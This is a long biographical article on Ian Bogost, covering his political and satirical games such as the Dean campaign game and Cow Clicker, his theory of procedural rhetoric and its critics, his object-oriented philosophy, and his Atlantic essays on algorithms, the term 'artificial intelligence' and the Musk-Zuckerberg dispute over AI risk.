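# Ian Bogost: game designer, media scholar and Atlantic technology critic

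## Education, Georgia Tech and the first political games

Ian Bogost is an American game designer, media scholar and journalist. He is a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, writes about technology for The Atlantic, and is a founding partner of the game studio Persuasive Games. Video game scholars know him mainly for "procedural rhetoric", the idea that a game's rules can make an argument. He became known to a wider public through Cow Clicker, a 2010 Facebook game that mocked Facebook games.

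### From comparative literature to Georgia Tech

Bogost earned a BA in philosophy and comparative literature at the University of Southern California in 1998, then an MA (2001) and a PhD (2004) in comparative literature at UCLA, according to his WashU faculty page, *Ian Bogost*. None of his degrees is in computing. In *Ian Bogost's response to Critical Simulation* (2004), he recalled that his teachers included Peggy Kamuf, Jonathan Culler and Samuel Weber. All three were deconstructionists, followers of the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that language is full of contradictions.

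Bogost writes in *About Me* that he worked in the technology industry, advertising and Hollywood before becoming a professor, including for the film composer Hans Zimmer's media group. He was also chief technology officer at Media Revolution in Santa Monica, according to WashU's *Bogost named Barbara and David Thomas Distinguished Professor* (2023), and he kept working for digital-media companies while in graduate school. In the early 2000s he co-founded Open Texture, a small educational publisher that had some success with an ancient Greek course for children.

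Bogost had not planned an academic career. In *The Company of Troublemakers*, an interview with Electron Dance, he said he had assumed that a university would make him teach something like French literature, when he wanted to pursue computing and the arts together. Georgia Tech let him do that. *Asking What Is Possible* (Bogost, Mateas and colleagues, 2013) describes how the university's School of Literature, Communication, and Culture kept people who both made digital media and theorized about it in a single department. One of them was Janet Murray, whose book *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997) gave Bogost the starting point for his own theory.

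He arrived as an assistant professor in fall 2004, a few months after finishing his doctorate. Andrea L. Foster profiled him that season in two articles for The Chronicle of Higher Education, which the blogger ltmurnau (2007) later reposted in *Serious Games*. Foster found his bookshelves still empty four weeks into the semester. He was an associate professor by April 2008, according to ISOJ's *Ian Bogost Interview* (2008), and a full professor in 2011, which is consistent with a note on an interview from that June at the teaching-materials site MERLOT. He directed the graduate program in digital media from 2010 to 2012, taking over from Murray.

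In September 2012 Georgia Tech gave him a named professorship, a place on the College of Computing faculty and the job of founding a Center for Media Studies. The university's announcement, *Bogost to Develop Center for Media Studies*, calls him "Dean's Distinguished Professor in Media Studies". Later pages give the title as Ivan Allen College Distinguished Chair in Media Studies. He held the position until he left in 2021, by which time he also had appointments in architecture and business. He had been at Georgia Tech for about 17 years, which he describes as "almost 20".

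### Persuasive Games and the Dean campaign

Bogost and Gerard LaFond founded Persuasive Games in 2003, before Bogost became a professor. The studio was meant to make games that "persuade, instruct, and engage", in the words of O'Reilly's *Ian Bogost*, a chapter from a book on online game pioneers. The games were to address social and political subjects, and the studio was also meant to make money. Bogost told Electron Dance that he kept it separate from Georgia Tech for legal and professional reasons, and worked on it in the minority of his time that the university allows faculty for outside projects.

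Its first notable client was Howard Dean, the former governor of Vermont, who was seeking the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Bogost made *The Howard Dean for Iowa Game* with Gonzalo Frasca, a game designer and researcher whose own company was in Uruguay. It was the first official video game of a US presidential campaign. *Video Games Go to Washington* (Bogost and Frasca, 2008) recounts that the pair had four weeks between their first conversation with the campaign and the launch, and only three of those to build the game. The Iowa caucus, the first contest of the primary season, was in January, and they thought a game released after Christmas might serve no purpose.

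Players placed virtual supporters on a map of Iowa. To activate each supporter, they played a short game in which they waved a sign on the sidewalk, knocked on doors, or handed out pamphlets. The score determined how effective that supporter would be, and players could not retry. The supporter then canvassed automatically while a gauge filled, and a full gauge gave the player another supporter to place. Supporters in the same region sped each other up. A clock counted down to caucus day, when the game ended and showed players how many supporters they had recruited.

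Each player's results also went to a central server. Regions where other people had done well that day turned a darker blue, and recruiting there became easier, so somebody who logged on late in the evening inherited a day of strangers' work. There was a shortcut as well. A player could send a real friend an instant message, and if it got through, the friend's screen name appeared on the map as a supporter. The studio's own page, Persuasive Games' *The Howard Dean for Iowa Game*, describes this as a fun way to "implicate unsuspecting people", and some players used it on Republicans. (Cow Clicker would later make fun of games that lean on their players' friends.)

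The campaign counted more than 40,000 people who tried the game in under two weeks, according to a New York Times item reposted on Daily Kos. The game reached 100,000 plays in the month before the caucus. In *Dean Gaming*, the game developer Andrew Stern (2003) wrote that he enjoyed pushing leaflets on harried passers-by in the game, and that it made him feel for the people who do this outdoors in winter.

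Dean lost Iowa and his campaign collapsed. Bogost and Frasca largely dismiss the question of whether a game could have prevented that, since it was one message among a great many. They are more receptive to the criticism that the game showed people campaigning for Dean but left out what he stood for. The campaign had wanted that focus. It was trying to reach sympathizers who hadn't yet volunteered, perhaps because "involvement" sounded vague, and the three small games were meant to make it concrete. Bogost was blunter in his 2007 book, writing that in this game "one amasses supporters in support of nothing more than support." He returned to the point in October 2012, when he told a Los Angeles radio station that people mostly wanted to talk about policy, according to Georgia Tech.

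His next political games were therefore about policy. *Activism*, for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, had players divide 10,000 virtual campaigners among six policy areas, and anyone who neglected an area lost. *Take Back Illinois*, for the state's House Republicans, consisted of four small games on medical malpractice, education, economic development and civic participation. Bogost took on both jobs in the same election season. He described himself to Foster as an independent.

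Later the studio moved beyond campaigns. *Airport Security* is about contraband rules, *Disaffected!* is a satire set in a copy shop, *Debt Ski* teaches students to handle money, and *Killer Flu* shows how influenza spreads. *Oil God* (2006) connects gas prices with how the oil industry works, and in 2007 The New York Times ran *Food Import Folly* as editorial content. These last two are newsgames, video games that report or comment on current events. The studio's work on newsgames contributed to a Georgia Tech research project funded by the Knight Foundation and to a co-written book, *Newsgames* (2010).

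### How a rule makes an argument

Bogost sets out the theory behind this work in *Persuasive Games: The Expressive Power of Videogames* (2007), where he defines procedural rhetoric as "the practice of persuading through processes in general and computational processes in particular". Hawreliak quotes this definition in *In Defense of Procedurality*.

The reasoning starts from Murray's point that computers, unlike other media, execute rules. Rules can represent things. Someone who builds a model of a hospital or a city has to decide what causes what and what to leave out, and together those decisions form a view of how it works. Bogost's simplest example is hide-and-seek, which needs no computer. An older child may have to count for longer so that the younger ones get a better chance to hide. That rule contains an idea of fairness, even if nobody states it.

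A player learns the rules by acting under them. Bogost calls the range of actions they permit the "possibility space", and he describes playing as exploring it. The persuasion happens during that exploration, and he explains it using Aristotle's concept of the enthymeme, an argument with a missing premise that the listener supplies. "Socrates is a man, so he will die" works because listeners fill in that men are mortal. In a game, the player supplies the missing step by doing something and seeing what follows. Hawreliak says this is persuasive because players feel they have "gotten there" themselves.

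The malpractice game from *Take Back Illinois*, which Foster described in detail, is a good example. The screen shows a small town with hospitals and a crowd of residents, each with a health indicator overhead. Players send residents to hospitals, keep the sick apart from the well, decide how much to spend on medical research, and cap the damages that malpractice victims can collect. The important rule is that if the cap is too high, hospitals turn gray and close, and eventually the whole medical system fails.

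So the player has to keep the cap low to keep the town healthy. The player supplies the premise that big payouts drive doctors out of practice, and reaches the position Illinois Republicans were campaigning on without any character having to argue for tort reform.

"The policy got lost on me," one player of the campaign advertisement wrote on Water Cooler Games, the blog that Bogost and Frasca ran. A hospital could close without any clear sign of which decision had caused it, and the residents stood so close together that they were hard to separate with a mouse. Other players accused Bogost of oversimplifying. He answered that he did agree with capping damages, but that this wasn't the game's only message because the result also depended on research spending. Murray saw in the game a conflict between treating everyone who needs care and a town's limited means.

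It is not known whether the game changed any votes. Bogost told Foster that games like it could influence voters far more than television advertisements and would be a staple of campaigns within five years. Michael McDonald, who taught politics at George Mason University, replied that he hadn't seen any scholarly research on this. Bogost's prediction did not hold up. *Ian Bogost on Games and Politics*, a blogger's notes on a talk he later gave at Harvard, mentions his column "Birth and Death of the Election Game".

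Bogost intended the theory to apply to more than elections. In an interview, Destructoid's *Ian Bogost wants to trouble you*, he resisted the usual label "serious games" because he associated it with games by and for institutions. He meant procedural rhetoric for designers as much as for critics. "It's a way of making things," he said in a talk at a gathering in Santa Cruz, quoted in EIS Blog's *Ian Bogost on “Procedural Rhetoric” (Media Systems)*.

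*Unit Operations* (2006), the more literary of Bogost's two other books from these years, presents a method for criticizing games. He looks for meaning in small, separate operations and how they combine, and distrusts explanations that start from one rigid system. The book also introduces "simulation fever", his phrase for a player's struggle with what a simulation includes and omits. *Racing the Beam* (2009), which he wrote with Nick Montfort, is about the Atari Video Computer System of 1977. The console had too little memory to hold a whole picture, so programmers had to prepare each line of the screen just ahead of the television's electron beam. Bogost also co-edits Platform Studies, a book series on how the technical design of computers influences what people create with them.

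### Sicart's objection

Critics soon asked what role Bogost's account left for the player. Miguel Sicart made the version of this criticism that scholars still argue over in *Against Procedurality* (2011). He takes Bogost to hold that designers put the meaning into the rules and that players merely set it going. It would follow that a person who misses the meaning has played the game wrongly. *Labour and Love* (2023), an article on the game *Spiritfarer*, uses Sicart's criticism.

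Sicart, who taught game design at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks instead that a game's meaning comes from what players do with it. They renegotiate rules, drop some and invent others, and they bring their own politics and values. He borrows from Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, the Frankfurt School philosophers who argued that modern reason had become a mere instrument, and calls the play that proceduralists want "instrumental", meaning that it is a task that serves somebody else's purpose and is close to work.

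Sicart's strongest evidence comes from other designers. Rod Humble made *The Marriage* (2007) to represent a marriage through abstract rules alone, then explained the rules on the game's website. Jason Rohrer published a statement about his game *Passage*. Sicart asks why a game would need such a statement if its rules contain the meaning. He also observes that games in this tradition tend to be single-player puzzles or management games with few possible moves, which makes it easier for the designer to predict what players will do. He would keep the theory, but he wants every analysis of a game's rules to come with an analysis of how people play it.

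Bogost has rejected this kind of reading, and he felt that another scholar misrepresented the book by writing that his framework "erases human agency". Hawreliak, then a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, argued at length that an enthymeme needs someone to complete it, and that players may do so in ways the designer never intended. Sicart replied amicably in the comments that Hawreliak had read Bogost more generously than he himself had, and that there were productive things to say between the two readings. Hawreliak, who had been rereading *Persuasive Games*, conceded that he might have applied the idea too broadly.

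Another reply, the blog essay *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, challenges Sicart's logic. Sicart seems to complain both that rules hold less meaning than proceduralists believe and that some games leave players no part in making the meaning. The essay argues that if rules can exclude players in this way, then rules can carry a message, and Bogost is right. On this view, Sicart dislikes preaching, which pamphlets and films do as well. The essay also points out that the technique is older than the term. In the 1960s Robert Abelson wrote a program, the "Goldwater machine", that imitated the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater by finding a way to blame communists for anything. *The usefulness of proceedurality* largely sides with Sicart but values procedurality as a practical model for designers who want to make meaningful games.

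The Dean game provides some of the best evidence against the strong view that rules alone settle what a game means. Bogost and Frasca admit that they took the sign-waving part almost exactly from *Kaboom!*, a notorious web game in which the player is a suicide bomber who runs along a street and detonates when the most people are near. They debated it at length and kept it, partly to "redeem" the mechanic. Apparently only one person, a commenter on the technology site Slashdot, spotted the likeness. With a placard in place of the bomb, the same rule was about democratic speech. The malpractice game depends more on its rules, since its claim lies in the link between the cap and the closures, but even there a player has to know that the number on the screen stands for damages.

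## Cow Clicker and the books on things and play

In 2010 the most popular games on Facebook were social games, a kind that Bogost disliked. These are played on a social network and often built around timed clicks, invitations to friends and small payments. The best known was Zynga's *FarmVille*, released in 2009, in which players click on squares of land to plow, plant and harvest them. By March 2010, 110 million people had signed up and 31 million played every day, according to *Cows, Clicks, Ciphers, and Satire* (Tyler, 2015).

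### A game about clicking a cow

That month *FarmVille* won an award at the Game Developers Conference, the industry's largest professional gathering. Bill Mooney, a Zynga vice president, used his acceptance speech to invite the independent developers in the audience to "come join us". Many of them had been making experimental games for years and found this insulting. Bogost had been listening to talks about social games and had thought of a nickname for the games, "cow clickers". At first he thought the name was enough of a joke by itself.

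He changed his mind in July, when the game scholar Jesper Juul invited him to speak against social games at a New York University seminar called "Social Games on Trial". In the launch essay on his website, titled *Cow Clicker*, Bogost explains that he doubted theory alone would clarify the subject for him or his audience. He built an example in three days, and *Cow Clicker* opened to the public on July 21, 2010.

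Each player got a cow on a plain green pasture. Clicking the cow made it moo and earned one point, called a "click". The player then had to wait six hours before clicking again, or skip the wait by spending "mooney", a currency bought with real money. Bogost maintained that the resemblance to the Zynga executive's name was a coincidence. Players could also spend mooney on cows in other colors and patterns, none of which did anything different. They could invite friends into their pasture and collect points from the friends' clicks, and they could announce each click on Facebook.

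These rules correspond to four objections Bogost made at the seminar. He took the first from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology leads people to see everything as a stock of resources. In a social game, friends become resources for the player, who needs their clicks, and for the company, which needs them to spread the game. Second, Bogost said these games seemed to exist only to exploit compulsive habits for money. Third, he complained that playing them was optional, since anyone could pay to skip what little there was to do. Fourth, he thought they spoiled players' time away from the game by making them worry about what they were missing.

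He did not object to playing with friends online. In 2004 he had written a scholarly paper on games whose players take part at different times, and the Dean game had worked that way. *Cow Clicker* was procedural rhetoric with about as few rules as a game can have, and he expected players to see what was wrong with social games by following those rules.

### The players who liked it

About 56,000 people had played *Cow Clicker* by October 2010, far fewer than played *FarmVille*. It was still the most successful game Bogost had developed, according to his friend Leigh Alexander, a game journalist, in Kotaku. Many early players, including Alexander, were in on the joke. Alexander compared posting the cow on Facebook to holding a protest sign.

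Other people just liked clicking the cow. Vogt (2011) introduced one of them, Cindy Barrett, in the radio story *Cow Clicker Founder*. She was annoyed that her brother kept beating her, with about 12 clicks a week to her 10. She befriended the game's top players, learned how they did it and had about 200 clicks within a day. Bogost told Vogt that as the ironic players drifted off, those who stayed began asking for new cows, including a "Cowthulhu" after H. P. Lovecraft's tentacled monster. Bogost was pleased that people were playing and made them a pirate cow, a ninja cow and a cow costing more than $100, which paid for a real one in a poor country. Players wrote cow poetry and printed T-shirts.

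Bogost was also getting hooked. In the launch essay he already described watching people play, adding features the parody didn't need, and feeling "compulsion and self-loathing" about it. Later he noticed that even when he was away from the game, he was worrying about what the cow clickers thought, which was what he had criticized in his fourth objection.

So he tried to make the game worse. He charged about $20 for a cow that was just the ordinary free one facing the other way, and people bought it. He added a random chance that a click would lose the player mooney. In early 2011 he extended the satire to gamification, the business fashion for adding points and rewards to things that aren't games. "Cowclickification" let developers put a clickable cow on their own websites, and *My First Cow Clicker* was a phone app that taught cow clicking to children too young for Facebook.

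The ending took most of a summer. Bogost had friends around the world hide clues that together predicted a "Cowpocalypse". A countdown clock appeared in the game. Every click took thirty seconds off it, and players could buy more time, for prices from 10 Facebook credits for an hour to 4,000 for a month. They spent about $700 on delays. The clock ran out on September 7, 2011, and all the cows vanished in what Bogost called a rapture, leaving only their shadows on the grass. The game kept running, and some people went on clicking where their cow used to be. When one player complained that it was no longer very fun, Bogost replied that it hadn't been very fun before.

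Bogost drew different conclusions about the game in different interviews. He told Vogt that the players had shown how resilient and creative people are, since they had made something of the game in spite of what he had put into it. He was less certain when he spoke to Alexander. He said that the serious players were innocent and "maybe they have a point", and he felt he owed it to himself to think that through. The game designer Raph Koster, also a friend, thought Bogost was too gloomy about it. In *Thoughts on Cow Clicker*, Koster (2010) pointed out that Bogost had brought a subtle critique of a genre to 50,000 people, who took it on its own terms and built on it creatively.

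Tyler draws on the literary theorist Linda Hutcheon, who argues that irony depends on an audience recognizing it. Her argument is close to Sicart's complaint about procedural rhetoric, which *Cow Clicker* supports better than the Dean game does. Everyone played under the same rules, but some found a critique in them while others found a pleasant way to compete with a brother. The rules affected people as Bogost had predicted, but being caught up in a compulsive game didn't persuade players that such games were bad.

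Bogost now calls *Cow Clicker* "perhaps my greatest accomplishment as a game designer and perhaps in general", though he has also written a rueful retrospective about it. In 2010 he cared more about another project, *A Slow Year*, a set of four games for the old Atari console, one for each season. Rhizome's *A Slow Year (2010)* quotes him as saying they are about "the experience of observing things". Leaves fall in the autumn game, and a cup of coffee cools by a window in the winter one. Each game takes up about a kilobyte. According to Kill Screen, Bogost called them game poems and published them with 1,024 computer-generated haiku. He also made 25 boxed cartridges by hand, priced at $500 each, and was still cutting felt for them during the countdown to the Cowpocalypse.

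*A Slow Year* won two awards at the IndieCade festival and is in the Smithsonian American Art Museum's permanent collection, according to WashU's *Games of future past*. Bogost guessed that it sold about as well as most poetry books. It also marks a change in his approach. In *A Microinterview with Ian Bogost*, he told The Believer that games relying entirely on looking "somewhat upset" the preference for rules over images that people associated with his theory.

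### What it is like to be a thing

Bogost's launch essay for *Cow Clicker* describes the game as an example of "carpentry", a term he was about to explain in his book *Alien Phenomenology, or What It's Like to Be a Thing* (2012). The book was his contribution to object-oriented ontology. Ontology is the study of what exists, and object-oriented ontologists hold that things exist in their own right and that human experience has no special place among them. *What is Object-Oriented Ontology?*, Bogost's definition for readers with no background in philosophy, names plumbers, cotton, bonobos, DVD players and sandstone as things that exist equally. His short essay *Understanding the "Experience" of Objects* makes clear that he doesn't mean they are equally valuable.

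The position is a response to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that people can know things only as they appear to human minds. Many later philosophers concluded that they should study human experience rather than things in themselves. Graham Harman, the main founder of object-oriented ontology, agrees with Kant that people have no direct access to things in themselves, but he thinks the same limit applies to every encounter between any two things. Ellis (2015), in *Object-Oriented Ontology's Endless Ethics*, gives the example of a billiard ball hitting a felt cushion. The ball meets the cushion only in the way a billiard ball can, just as a person who walks into a branch meets it only in a human way. If so, human perception is one of many kinds of encounter, and philosophers have no good reason to study only that one.

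Bogost came to this through the Atari. While writing *Racing the Beam*, he learned to program its graphics chip line by line, which he said felt more like plowing a field than painting a picture. The machine's parts fascinated him as much as the games did, and he began to wonder what it was like to be one of those parts. The question comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that a full scientific account of how bats navigate by echo would still leave out what it is like to be a bat. Bogost asks the same question about everything. He grants that objects "don't really have experiences like our own", and by a thing's experience he means roughly how it takes in and responds to other things. Anyone describing that experience has to guess and use metaphors, and can never check the result.

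Bogost thinks academics write too much and too obscurely, and that philosophers who work only in words tend to overrate language. He wants them to build things too, a practice he calls carpentry. He defines it as "making things that explain how things make their world", in a passage that the literary scholar Sandy Alexandre quotes in her review.

One of Bogost's own examples is the Latour Litanizer, a program that makes lists from the titles of random Wikipedia articles. It is named after the French thinker Bruno Latour, who liked to put lists of unrelated things in his books to remind readers how much there is in the world besides people. A person writing such a list picks things that seem interestingly different, so the list reflects the writer's taste. Bogost argued that the program removes this bias.

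It replaces it with Wikipedia's, as the artist and critic Katherine Behar points out. In *An Introduction to OOF* (object-oriented feminism), Behar (2016) writes that women make up only about 10 percent of the site's contributors and that its articles are known to neglect them. Her main criticism concerns a second program, which Bogost made for the website of a 2010 symposium on object-oriented ontology at Georgia Tech. It showed a random photograph from the image site Flickr tagged "object", "thing" or "stuff". A dean at a women's college opened the page, saw a woman in a bunny suit, and concluded that the philosophy was about treating women as objects. Bogost changed the search to exclude pictures tagged "sexy", "woman" or "girl".

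Bogost tells this story in *Alien Phenomenology*. He says the dean's reading was understandable but unintended, and that nothing in object-oriented ontology supports sexist objectification. He also admits that his fix risked "excluding a whole category of units from the realm of being", which is awkward for a philosophy in which everything exists equally. Behar replies that the picture wasn't a mistake. She argues that a philosopher who says people are objects among others has to address the long history of treating some people as objects, and she thinks Bogost removed the evidence instead of discussing it. Her argument is stronger. By Bogost's own definition, the program was good carpentry because it showed how Flickr and its users sort the world, and the bunny suit was part of the result.

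A more basic doubt is whether carpentry differs from art. In *Notes on Ian Bogost's Alien Phenomenology*, the programmer and artist Darius Kazemi (2012) liked the idea of carpentry very much but wasn't satisfied with Bogost's answer that carpenters build with philosophy in mind. He found it odd for an object-oriented philosopher to rely on the maker's intentions, since nobody can recover these from the object. Bogost had compared carpentry to lab equipment, and Kazemi noted that labs are full of tape and paperclips that nobody designed for science. In *Carpentry vs. Art*, Bogost (2013) answered that a scalpel isn't art because it is part of the practice of medicine, and that carpentry is part of philosophy in the same way. He now counted as carpentry even things that people use for philosophy but didn't make for it, including art. This answers Kazemi's objection about paperclips, but it also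 means that almost anything can be carpentry if a philosopher uses it.

Ellis asks why anyone should attempt all this if the results can't be checked. The best reason she finds in the book is that failing to understand things teaches people humility and respect for them. But she observes that this is a human ethics, offered by people to people, in a philosophy that is supposed to look past them. An interview Bogost gave when the book came out, Design Observer's *Secret Lives Of Things* (2012), tends to support her. He said that people think of everything as a tool for human use, and that this isn't making them "more content, secure, or prosperous". This extends his first objection to social games from friends to the whole world, and it appeals to what is good for people. He also gave a simpler reason, which Ellis's argument doesn't address, that stuff is interesting, as any child knows.

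The two book series that Bogost co-edits, Platform Studies and Object Lessons, reflect the same interest. He edits Object Lessons with Christopher Schaberg for Bloomsbury, and each of its short books is about one ordinary thing.

### Play and its limits

*Play Anything* (2016) brings games and things together for a general audience. It opens in a shopping mall, where Bogost is hurrying and pulling his small daughter along. She is playing a game of stepping on the floor tiles without touching the lines between them, and his pulling makes it harder. She didn't choose the mall, the pace or the size of the tiles, but she has accepted them and found something to do with them.

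Bogost locates play in things and describes it, in a remark quoted by ArtsJournal, as "the work of figuring out what a thing can do". People usually think of play as freedom from rules, or as the opposite of work. For Bogost, a thing's limits matter because they give players something to work with. Soccer would be a worse game if players could use their hands. He also distinguishes fun from pleasure. In his account, fun comes from paying close attention to a thing and finding something new in it, which can be tiring or frustrating. He therefore disagrees with Mary Poppins that a spoonful of sugar makes a chore enjoyable. People who add sugar assume that the chore itself has nothing to offer, as do people who gamify it by adding points.

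Bogost argues against irony, which he calls "ironoia", a mistrust of things, as paranoia is a mistrust of people. Someone who buys an ugly sweater as a joke can own it without admitting to liking it, and is safe from disappointment. Bogost thinks this person also never finds out whether the sweater is any good.

This recalls *Cow Clicker*. The ironic players got the joke and left, but the sincere ones stayed and explored what they could do with a cow and a six-hour timer, much as the girl in the mall did with the tiles. The book can be read as Bogost's considered answer to a question he had asked himself in 2011, whether those sincere players had a point.

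The advice to accept limits and look for the fun in them is good for somebody stuck in a mall, where nobody profits from which floor tiles people step on. It is less clearly good when a company profits from the limits, as Zynga did by setting its timers to make money from people's impatience. Bogost had objected to this in 2010.

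## The Atlantic and his first essays on AI, 2013 to 2021

Bogost has written for The Atlantic since 2013, when he already held his chair at Georgia Tech. He describes his position since then as "Contributing Editor or Contributing Writer". *A Pessimist’s Guide to the Future of Technology*, the Berkman Klein Center's page about a talk he gave at Harvard in 2017, lists him as a contributing editor, while pages from 2026 list him as a contributing writer. He has written, edited and commissioned hundreds of articles for the magazine, which also published Object Lessons essays alongside Bloomsbury's books.

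Bogost writes about more than technology. The favorites he lists on his website include stories about stick shifts, heat pumps, open-plan houses, grade inflation, airports, slushies and the pumpkin spice latte. In his journalism, Bogost first wrote about AI as part of a more general complaint about how people talk about computers.

### Algorithms in place of God

In "The Cathedral of Computation", which Georgia Tech dates to January 15, 2015, Bogost argued that people who considered themselves too scientific for religion had begun to worship computers. By then, journalists and TED speakers were saying that algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for calculating something, ruled the world. Bogost suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "God" in such claims to see whether the meaning changed.

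Part of his argument is that people tend to explain their own time through its newest machine and forget that earlier generations did the same. Bogost took an example from the writer Nicholas Carr, who had observed that people thought their brains ran "like clockwork" after the mechanical clock arrived, and "like computers" once they had software. Carr added that this time the change went deeper than metaphor, because brains physically adapt to the tools people use. Bogost thought Carr had just swapped one metaphor for another and was now treating neuroscience as the final truth.

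Bogost also argues that these systems consist of more than code. Making a rubber duck and getting it to a shop takes vinyl, the labor of Chinese workers, diesel fuel and steel shipping containers, though the duck looks as if a machine stamped it out. A Google search likewise depends on data centers, air conditioners, security guards and financial markets as well as code. These lists are very like the ones his Latour Litanizer made. His best evidence, in the part of the essay that a blog reposted as *The Cathedral of Computation* (2018), is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to better predict which films people would like. Netflix closed the contest in 2009, but the method didn't improve its performance very much. The company played down ratings and turned to very specific genres, such as "Emotional Hindi-Language Movies for Hopeless Romantics".

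Bogost called algorithms "caricatures" because they turn some of the logic of a complicated part of the world into a process and leave out the rest. He had been saying this about games for a decade, but he thought people know that a game is a caricature. Nobody should mistake *SimCity* for an urban planning tool, he thought, yet people make a similar mistake about Google and Facebook.

He saw two dangers in this, which Michael Sacasas, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Central Florida, explains in The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. If people treat the effects of software as inevitable, nobody has to take responsibility for them. People may also forget that a program offers one limited view of the world, and treat its output as scripture. Bogost wasn't asking anyone to give up computers. He wrote at the end that "a culture with computers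 in it" "might be all right," in a passage quoted in *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015).

Sacasas agreed with most of this but thought the problem was much older. Bogost presented the worship of algorithms as a lapse from the Enlightenment's faith in reason. Sacasas preferred the account of the historian David Noble, who traced a Western "religion of technology" back about a thousand years and meant the phrase literally. Noble devoted a chapter to AI and found that a wish for disembodied, immortal minds had inspired many of its leading researchers. If Noble is right, showing people that algorithms are ordinary may not help much, because the hopes are older than the algorithms. Bogost's account of how Google and Netflix work doesn't depend on whether Noble is right.

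### Whether "artificial intelligence" means anything

Two years later, Bogost made a similar argument about the term "artificial intelligence". *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*, which The Atlantic published on March 4, 2017 and Nextgov reprinted, starts with science fiction films, where machines count as AI because they are sentient, or at least self-aware enough to act with expertise and surprise people. Bogost allowed that self-driving cars might, generously, count too because they combine sensors, data and computation to do something complex, but he considered most other products that companies called AI "just software".

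Bogost gave several examples. Google was funding Perspective, a machine-learning system for spotting toxic comments, but simple typos could defeat it. An AI "barrier" for the American border amounted to sensor networks and automated kiosks, possibly with built-in profiling. A "Tennis Club AI" was a line sensor that used off-the-shelf computer vision. Facebook's AI for detecting suicidal thoughts was little more than a filter that matched patterns in posts and flagged them for human staff. When Twitter began hiding posts from blocked, muted and new accounts, some commentators credited its AI, but he thought the company had done little more than add a few clauses to its database queries. He dismissed most chatbots as "glorified phone trees" or automated Mad Libs, and cited a consultancy's finding that 40 percent of people gave up on them after one interaction.

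Companies had reasons to use the term "artificial intelligence" anyway. Michael McDonough, an economist at Bloomberg Intelligence, had tracked mentions of it in earnings calls and found a huge increase over two years. A Deloitte report said that AI had "revolutionized" how people work and live, without giving specifics.

Bogost asked Charles Isbell, an AI researcher and a colleague at Georgia Tech, for a stricter definition of AI. Isbell's first answer was "Making computers act like they do in the movies." He then said that the system has to learn over time in response to changes in its environment, and that what it learns has to be interesting enough that humans need some effort to learn it. Bogost's example of learning was a Netflix program that tries to improve the quality of compressed video. Netflix uses data from human viewers to train an algorithm that then makes choices about transmission.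 A robot that assembles cars doesn't meet Isbell's definition because it only repeats what somebody programmed it to do.

These conditions don't separate Bogost's examples as cleanly as he implies. The Twitter filter seems to meet neither. But Perspective came out of machine learning, and people find it hard to decide which comments are toxic and often disagree. Typos could fool Perspective, which shows that it did the job badly, not that it failed to meet the conditions.

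Bogost was undecided about the term "artificial intelligence". Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted to replace it with "anthropic computing", meaning programs that behave like people or interact with them. Bogost thought Kaplan could be right. He also saw some merit in keeping Isbell's high standard, because a comparison with the robots in films would remind everyone that present-day systems were "nothing special". He was much more definite that Twitter, Facebook and Google hadn't built better town halls, libraries or newspapers, only different ones run by computers. He thought people should judge each as a particular piece of software in a particular corporation.

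Jim Davies, a Georgia Tech graduate and a friend of Isbell's, disagreed in *The “Artificial Intelligence” Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*. He argued that listing AI systems that work badly doesn't show the term is meaningless, any more than bad paintings make the word "painting" meaningless. He said that simple systems also count as AI, and that the tennis sensor's computer vision was available off the shelf only because AI researchers had worked on it for 60 years. He also argued that Bogost could tell some products didn't use AI techniques only if he knew what those techniques were, so the term had to mean something.

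Davies also rejected the condition about effort. People learn to see, move and speak without trying, so Isbell's rule would exclude three of the field's main areas of research. Davies suspected that Bogost had confused two meanings of AI, the field that develops techniques for machine thinking and a hypothetical single system that can do nearly every kind of thinking a human can. He also drew a comparison with games, Bogost's own subject. Plenty of games are no fun, and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein chose "game" as his example of a word whose uses share only a family resemblance, yet nobody concludes that the word is meaningless.

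Davies is right about the definition, and his point about language has become stronger because large language models are best known for holding conversations, which small children learn to do without lessons. Davies conceded that people use "AI" as a buzzword to sell things, but he said little about the effects of this, which were Bogost's main concern.

*How (Not) to Talk about AI*, a post on CASTAC's blog about the anthropology of technology, calls Bogost's case convincing but describes two risks in the phrase "just software". The first is that it invites an old reply from AI researchers, who have complained since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked their field that critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. The second is that technology companies like the phrase too. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had just published a manifesto that used the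 word "tool" ten times and mentioned AI seven times. A tool sounds neutral, as if only its users decided what it was for. Bogost's full conclusion avoids this problem because it also mentions the corporation, but people are more likely to remember "just software".

### Musk, Zuckerberg and catastrophic risk

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of American governors that AI needed regulation before people saw "robots going down the street killing people". Mark Zuckerberg called this kind of talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Bogost wrote about the quarrel that month in *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), an Atlantic essay that Nextgov also ran. It is his most direct piece on whether AI might, as he put it, "kill us all".

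Bogost thought Musk and Zuckerberg were protecting their personal brands rather than debating ideas. The term "artificial intelligence" had become so vague that anybody could give it the meaning they preferred. People had long compared Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor and industrialist who becomes Iron Man in Marvel's comics, and Musk's companies were worth more if investors believed the comparison. An existential threat from machines suits that image because stopping it would take huge industrial projects. Zuckerberg's company dealt in text, pictures and video for billions of ordinary users, and fear of computers might drive them away. People had also recently mocked him when he showed off Jarvis, an AI he had built for his house.

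Bogost partly sympathized with Musk. He found rockets and tunnels a "welcome relief" because so much of life had become intangible. On the danger itself, he wrote only that "even if the threat of a robot apocalypse is unlikely", Musk had reason to push for aggressive contingency plans. That sentence is about Musk's incentives, and neither it nor the rest of the argument commits Bogost to a view of how likely the threat is. Musk could have been promoting himself and still have been right about AI, and the same is true of Zuckerberg.

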